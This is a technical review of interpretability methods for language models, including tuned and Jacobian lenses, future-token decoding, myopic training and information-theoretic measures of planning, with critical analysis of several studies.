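When the target is the true next token, the formula uses losses instead of divergences. A tuned lens trained to match the final prediction is not necessarily the best lens for predicting real text, so using its loss tends to make the result too low.

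The logit lens is the member of the family with A = I and b = 0, so its divergence is an upper bound on Kₗ. If a layer held the final state in rotated form, the best tuned lens would undo the rotation and reach zero divergence, however large the logit lens's divergence was.

The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no significant effect on its results. That comparison was exploratory and used a single training run per lens.

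A layer can retain other information even when the divergence is small. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the sequence of tuned-lens predictions across layers contained picture details that the model did not need for its answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that information the model relies on later may not appear among the top-ranked tokens.

### Computation inside the lens

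A trained lens can make predictions that the model has not yet computed. At layer 0 the state is only the embedding of the current token, but a lens can learn during training that "York" often follows "New". Some of the correct predictions at layer 1 probably come from the lens in this way. To estimate this effect, researchers could train a lens on the embeddings alone and subtract the usable information it finds from the amount found at layer 1, much as conditional probing does with a baseline.

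The normalisation after the affine map adds computation. Suppose the state records two independent fair bits as +1 or −1, and their exclusive-or determines which of two tokens comes next. A lens can map the state to a vector with a small constant in one coordinate and a large multiple of the bits' sum in another. If the bits differ, their sum is zero, and normalisation enlarges the constant enough for the readout to give the correct token a probability near one. If the bits agree, normalisation shrinks the constant to nearly zero, and the readout gives both tokens about equal probability. The lens therefore extracts about half a bit of information that no linear probe could.

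Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on prompts requiring unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to show the final output rather than those steps. The lens's training rewards the use of any pattern in the hidden state that correlates with the final prediction, whether or not the model has reached that prediction yet.

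The study proposes a Jacobian lens, which replaces Aₗ with the average derivative of the final states with respect to the state at layer l, computed over 1,000 prompts. The lens estimates how a small change in the state would affect the model's output at the current and later positions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. The lens's top tokens changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then, in the last layers, to the next piece of the word being copied. In such cases, the middle layers diverge from the final prediction because they encode something other than a guess about the next token. The readouts were noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The study still finds the logit lens useful, though less reliable in early layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* prefers the Jacobian lens in practice, partly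 because it takes little compute, but expects it to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same parts of the hidden state as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, removing each direction by setting the state's component along it to the average value. They then removed the same directions from the states in the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens but not the model. The lens therefore does not depend on features that don't affect the model's output. But later layers may still have to turn those features into a prediction, so the test does not show when the model forms its prediction.

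Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that models answering multiple-choice questions first ranked the valid letters, A to D, at the top and only later chose among them. To test this timing more directly, they replaced the state at one layer with the state from a different task, in which the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter if they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they replaced it in a later one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this switch happened close to the layer where the lens first ranked only valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B the two layers did not match, because related but invalid words such as "neutral" stayed among the top-ranked tokens and delayed the transition that the lens predicted.

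## Information about tokens further ahead

The logit lens and the tuned lens translate a hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Later positions also attend to that state, so it may hold information about tokens further ahead. To measure that information, we have to separate it from what the next token will provide anyway. For example, a state that predicts "New" also helps to predict "York", but the word "New" alone would help too.

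### Conditioning on the tokens in between

For the token k steps ahead, the quantity we need is

I(hₜ; Xₜ₊ₖ | Xₜ₊₁, …, Xₜ₊ₖ₋₁),

the information that the state adds once we know the tokens in between. By the chain rule, these terms add up to the state's information about the next k tokens together.

Suppose two equally likely contexts give different states. The table shows three ways in which the text could continue, with the state's information in bits:

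| Continuation | About the next token | About the one after | About the one after, given the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New York" or "Los Angeles", depending on the context | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "the cat" or "the dog", depending on the context | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A random bit, then its exclusive-or with a bit from the context | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unconditional information is too high in the first row and too low in the third.

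The exact conditional information that a hidden state carries about a later token is the same at every layer from the first upwards, because a state almost surely determines its context. It is therefore a property of the text rather than the model. Conditional probing gives a usable measure if the baseline consists of the current token and the tokens between it and the later one. Without that baseline, the measure includes what common word pairs alone would predict.

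Even if a hidden state contains information about tokens further ahead, the model may not have computed that information for later use. Showing that it did requires a comparison with a model whose training gave no incentive to compute information for later use.

### Greedy decoding

Many studies take the model's own continuation as the target. Under greedy decoding, the model always adds its most probable token, so the prompt determines the whole continuation. The state almost surely determines the prompt, and therefore

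I(hₜˡ; X̂ₜ₊₁, …, X̂ₜ₊ₖ) = H(X̂ₜ₊₁, …, X̂ₜ₊ₖ).

This is the largest value possible, and it already holds at layer 1. It would also hold for a model that does no planning. Suppose a model writing a poem computes each rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Someone with the first state could recover the prompt, run a copy of the model and see the rhyme, so the state contains full information about a rhyme that the model has not yet computed.

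If the model samples its tokens at random, the prompt no longer determines the continuation. The exact information is then I(Cₜ; X̂ₜ₊₁, …, X̂ₜ₊ₖ), which is still the same at every layer from the first onward and does not depend on preparation.

### Later tokens from a single state

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, made an early attempt to decode later tokens from one hidden state. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and compared three kinds of decoder:

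- **Linear maps** from the state to the token scores at a later position, or to the last-layer state there, which the model's readout then decodes.
- **Transplants into a fixed prompt.** The researchers ran the model on a generic prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and replaced the state at its last position with the state under study. The model then continued from there.
- **Transplants into a learned prompt**, which consists of ten freely adjustable vectors instead of words. Training adjusted them, separately for each layer, to make the continuation match the original one.

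The test measured how often the decoder's top token matched the token that GPT-J would produce. For the token after the next, learned prompts reached more than 48 percent at some layers. They worked best at layer 14, where the linear maps reached about 25 percent and the fixed prompts about 20 percent. A bigram baseline, which uses counts of adjacent tokens in 900,000 documents, reached 20.1 percent. Accuracy with learned prompts was 26 percent when the model's confidence was below 30 percent, and 95 percent when its confidence was above 90 percent. Accuracy was no higher for multi-token names such as "New York" than for other text, so the result does not come only from such names.

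The comparison between decoders is uneven because, in the transplant tests, the model also receives the actual tokens in between, while the linear maps receive only the state. The 48 percent result is therefore conditional on those tokens, and the right baseline would be the same learned prompt followed by the same tokens, without the transplanted state. GPT-J predicts what follows "New" far better than a table of word pairs does, so the bigram baseline probably understates what the model can do without the transplanted state. The test positions were also easier than average, because Pal and colleagues kept only those at which GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

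With learned prompts, accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues suggest that the middle layers encode the later tokens. However, the method would produce a decline toward the last layer whatever information the states hold, because a transplanted state can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it. There are no layers above the last, so a state transplanted there cannot affect the token after the next.

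### Preparation and by-products

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a state might help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because a later position will need it. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same features are also useful later.

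Pre-caching can arise during training because gradients from the loss at later positions flow back through attention to the states at earlier positions, which teaches the model to compute information there that later positions need. Wu and colleagues blocked these gradients, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but its training doesn't reward those states for being useful later. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model, measures how much pre-caching helps.

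They first built a task that requires preparing for later tokens. At each position n the model reads a random number xₙ. With probability p it must output sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), and otherwise xₙ. The easy solution is to compute the sine of each number as it arrives and add up the stored values when needed. Linear probes showed that ordinary two-layer transformers did this. A probe could not have computed the sines itself, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x. With p = 0.01 the transformers still computed the sines, although about 90 percent of them were never needed. Their scaled loss was then 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

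The gap was much smaller on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, reading past states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 nats, or 94 percent, of that reduction. The third row tests whether preparing for later tokens makes next-token prediction less accurate. If it did so substantially, a model that does not prepare for later tokens should have a clearly lower loss, but its loss was only 0.02 nats lower. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do.

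The gap grew with model size among Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Those experiments started from checkpoints with ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from undoing preparation that the models had already learned. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for long-range planning.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps the next prediction at one position also appears at positions where it does not help. They split each training update into a part that comes from the next token, a part that comes from later tokens through the state, and a part that bypasses the state. They then added up how much each part moved a feature toward its final form.

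Some squares on an Othello board do not affect which moves are legal next. In a model trained on Othello moves, the next-token part had no clear effect on the features for these squares (95 percent confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both had positive effects. The states therefore contained information with no use for the next move, and much of it came from circuit sharing. Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing, so the states of a myopic model can also hold such information.

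Rofin and colleagues also found a much larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues had. Tiny models trained on children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. One reason may be that Rofin and colleagues block the corrections after the model has computed the keys and values for attention, while Wu and colleagues block them before. Blocking them after means that the matrices that produce keys and values cannot learn from later positions at all, which handicaps the model more than a lack of preparation would.

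Gemma 2 2B is too large to retrain, so Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and used KL divergence to compare the change in later predictions with the change in the next one. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further on. The features that mattered most for later predictions were less aligned with these maps than the other features were. They regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, because the information a linear map decodes about later tokens comes mainly from features that help predict the next token. But a model can also prepare information that doesn't resemble a later token. In the sine task, the model stores values that it adds up only later, and a linear map trained to predict the final output might not use them. The result is therefore stronger evidence about linear decoding of later tokens than about how much the model prepares.

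### Codes for whole blocks of states

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, estimate mutual information between large groups of states. Their method has five steps.

1. Run texts through a frozen model and collect a block of states, such as the states at all prompt positions in every layer but the last.
2. Train a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, on these blocks. Its encoder turns each block into one vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Its decoder tries to rebuild the block from the entry. The number of the entry is the block's code.
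3. Train another VQ-VAE on the last-layer state from which the model predicts a later token.
4. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and compute the plug-in estimate of their mutual information.
5. Divide by the largest value in the same comparison.

The last step sets the highest point of every curve to 1, so the results describe relative changes, not amounts in bits. There were 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for each later state, which limits the information to 6 bits.

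The first experiment used sentences from an artificial grammar with mainly local rules. The information shared between the prompt's code and later states fell to about one fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. The decline was similar in a model with over 300 million parameters.

The second task was to find a path through a graph. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. The path has two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long one. Here the shared information did not decay steadily. In the short version, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this pattern to working backwards from the goal.

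A simpler explanation is that the second intermediate node is easier to identify from the prompt, whether or not the model works backwards. Each graph has two correct paths, and nothing else connects to node 2, so only two nodes appear next to it in the list of edges. Node 1 also has dead ends attached to it, so more nodes appear next to it.

Neither experiment conditions on the tokens in between, so information about the second node may overlap with information about the first. Conditioning on even one earlier decision would require counts for 256 × 64 × 64, or about a million, combinations of codes. Mutual information is also symmetric, and the model computes later states by attending to the prompt. A later state that retains information about the prompt therefore shares information with the prompt's states, even if the model did no planning while processing the prompt. The fast decay on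 the grammar could mean that later states retain less information about the prompt, rather than that the model plans only a few tokens ahead.

### The path not taken

A third experiment tested whether the prompt's states contain information about a correct answer that the model does not give. For graphs that the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about a decoy path that never reaches the goal. The paths share no intermediate nodes. They compared ordinary training with multi-token training, in which extra output heads also predict later tokens:

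| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the codes carried more information about the unused solution than about the decoy. The unused solution is a path in the prompt rather than a later state, so memory in later states cannot explain the result. Multi-token training had no consistent effect, lowering the ratio on short paths and raising it on long ones.

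The ratios for short and long paths are not comparable. The researchers gave each whole short path one of 512 codes, but on long paths they measured the information about each node separately and averaged it, so the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 may come partly from the change of method.

A ratio above 1 is also weak evidence that the model considers both solutions. The unused path contains a node next to the goal (node 2) and the decoy does not, so a code that only reflects which nodes are next to the goal would favour the unused path. Applying the same procedure to an untrained model would show how much of the ratio comes from the prompt alone.

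### Are learned codes better than learned probes?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues present their method as free of the confounds of probing, such as a probe that learns the task itself. Their VQ-VAE avoids this confound because it is trained without labels, but the results still depend on which differences between states it learns to keep.

Suppose a prompt's state stores two independent fair bits. One determines the next token and the other determines the token ten steps later. A codebook with two entries can keep only one of them, and reconstruction is best if it keeps the bit that moves the state further. If it keeps the first bit, the measured information falls from 1 bit to 0 over ten tokens. If it keeps the second, the information rises from 0 to 1. Stretching the state along one direction can turn one result into the other, even though the stretch is invertible. A linear probe trained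 to predict either token would find the bit that determines it in both cases.

The codes in these experiments had to leave out a lot. For short paths, one of 256 codes stood for an average of 591,360 numbers, and the reconstruction error was 75 percent of the block's length. For the grammar, the error was 47 percent.

Two of the paper's arguments against probes are also weaker than they seem. The first is that a probe achieves zero loss on a target that never varies, which would make the state look highly informative. This is a problem for raw losses but not for V-information, which measures how much lower the probe's loss is than that of a predictor without the state. Both losses are zero here, so the V-information is zero. The second argument is that multiplying a numerical target by a constant changes its V-information under squared error. This is true, but it does not affect tokens, which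 have no scale, or R², which does not depend on scale.

The paper's validation tests use pairs of variables, A and B, whose mutual information is known. A takes 1,024 equally likely values, and B equals A with a probability that the researchers varied. They assigned real hidden states to each value, trained the codes on these states and compared the estimated mutual information with the known amount. The estimates were in the correct order for every codebook size, even when each value had 16 unrelated blocks of states.

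Any fixed set of codes would pass this test of order, including arbitrary ones. B is in effect a copy of A with some probability q and an independent draw otherwise. The joint distribution of the two codes is therefore qJ + (1 − q)P, where J applies if B always copies A and P if the codes are independent. Their mutual information is

D(qJ + (1 − q)P ‖ P).

This is zero at q = 0 and convex in q, so it can never fall as q rises. Normalisation then scales even a tiny dependence up to the full range. The estimates also came closer to the true curve with larger codebooks, which is better evidence. But the tests never compare targets that depend on different features of a state, as tokens at different distances do. For such targets, the estimated order can depend on which features the code keeps.

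In an appendix on sampling error, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues correct the bias of the plug-in estimate, which is computed from counts, in the wrong direction. They state that counting underestimates mutual information by (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for K₁ and K₂ codes and N samples, and they add this amount. Counting overestimates mutual information, so the correction should be subtracted, and adding it doubles the error. With 256 and 64 codes, the bias is about 0.12 bits for 100,000 samples and 0.01 bits for a million. They describe their samples as very large and report that a different estimator, designed to limit the worst-case error, gave essentially identical values, so the mistake probably changes little.

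A similar slip matters more in their experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They divided the last 192 tokens of each prompt into blocks of 16 and measured how much information each block's code shared with the state that determines the next token. The most recent block and the upper layers shared the most, though earlier blocks and lower layers also shared some. Within the most recent block, the first 15 positions appeared to add only about 0.3 on the normalised scale, which they took as a sign that the block's information came mainly from its final position.

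The earlier positions' contribution is the information in the whole block minus that in the final position. The paper instead subtracts the information in the earlier positions, which gives what the final position adds to them. It also approximates the subtracted term with the whole block's information about the following decision. The value of 0.3 is therefore the drop in shared information from one decision to the next and does not show that the final position dominates. The preference for recent blocks does not depend on this calculation.

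### Predicting the next hidden state

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, ask how much of each new hidden state cannot be predicted from the earlier ones. If the states are exact, the earlier states determine the earlier tokens, so the only new information is the current token, which contributes H(Xₜ|Cₜ₋₁) on average. By this measure, random text would be the most informative.

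To exclude such noise, Herrmann and colleagues insert an extra layer, which they call PHi, for "prediction of hidden states". An encoder turns the state hₜ into a Gaussian distribution q over a vector zₜ. The model draws zₜ from this distribution, and the layers above receive only a state rebuilt from zₜ. A second network predicts the distribution of zₜ from the earlier vectors. If p is its prediction, the PHi loss is

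D( q(zₜ|hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ).

Training minimises the sum of this loss and the next-token loss, so storing a nat of new information is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss on later tokens by at least a nat. zₜ should therefore contain little information about a random token that doesn't help predict later ones. On average, the PHi loss equals the conditional mutual information I(zₜ; hₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) plus the predictor's own error, so it is an upper bound on the new information that passes through the layer.

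The researchers trained transformers and an older type of recurrent network on four kinds of sequence: memorised strings, output from a few memorised automata, output from new automata, and random tokens. An automaton here is a small hidden Markov model, like the sources in the belief-state experiments. Next-token loss was lowest for memorised material and highest for random tokens. PHi loss was high only for new automata, whose rules the model had to infer from the text.

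Among new automata, the PHi loss also rose with the number of bits needed to describe the automaton, with a correlation of 0.37 after adjusting for the next-token loss. For example, an automaton with 8 states, 16 possible moves and 8 tokens needs 144 bits to describe its moves (3 bits each for the start, end and token of every move), plus the bits to specify which tokens it uses.

In Llama 3.2 3B, with only the PHi layer trained, unfamiliar literature and code had a higher PHi loss than software licences, multiplication tables or shuffled words. The difference was clearest when the PHi layer was placed after layers 18 to 24, and the later experiments used those placements. Inserting it in lower layers badly damaged the model's predictions. For mathematics problems, the correlation between PHi loss and difficulty was only 0.079. When one of two solutions written by the model was correct, it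 was more likely to be the one with the higher PHi loss, although choosing the solution with the lower next-token loss identified the correct one 71 percent of the time.

A high PHi loss can reflect either inference or plain storage of information for later use. If a random string appears twice, the model must store the first copy to predict the second, which raises the loss even though copying is simple.

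In *Multiple Token Divergence*, Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) call the PHi layer invasive and unstable and propose a replacement. Some models have a small extra head that predicts the token after the next from the current states, often with the next token's embedding as input too. Their measure is the KL divergence from the full model's prediction of that token, made one step later, to the head's prediction. A low value means the earlier states, the new token and one shallow block are enough to closely approximate the full model's prediction.

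The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a model has learned that a text is either entirely random or a single token repeated. It takes one bit to find out which, so the PHi loss is low. But the prediction may change from uniform to certain, a divergence of about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Access to the new token removes most of this difference. The divergence correlated with the complexity of new automata at 0.52 with that access, and negatively without it.

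The studies found opposite relationships between these measures and correct reasoning. In MiMo-7B, an open model with such a head, divergence was higher for harder mathematics problems, but correct solutions had lower divergence than incorrect ones. Choosing the solution with lower divergence was right 67 percent of the time, whereas in Llama 3.2 3B, solutions with higher PHi loss were more likely to be correct. *Multiple Token Divergence* suggests that some models overcomplicate their reasoning and others oversimplify it. The model and the measure both differed between the studies, so the results cannot show which caused the reversal.

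The version with access to the new token comes close to the conditional quantity that look-ahead requires, because the head predicts the token after next from both the earlier states and the next token. It lacks only a baseline, which researchers could get by training the same head on token embeddings alone. The difference between the two divergences would estimate how much usable information the earlier states add about the model's later prediction.
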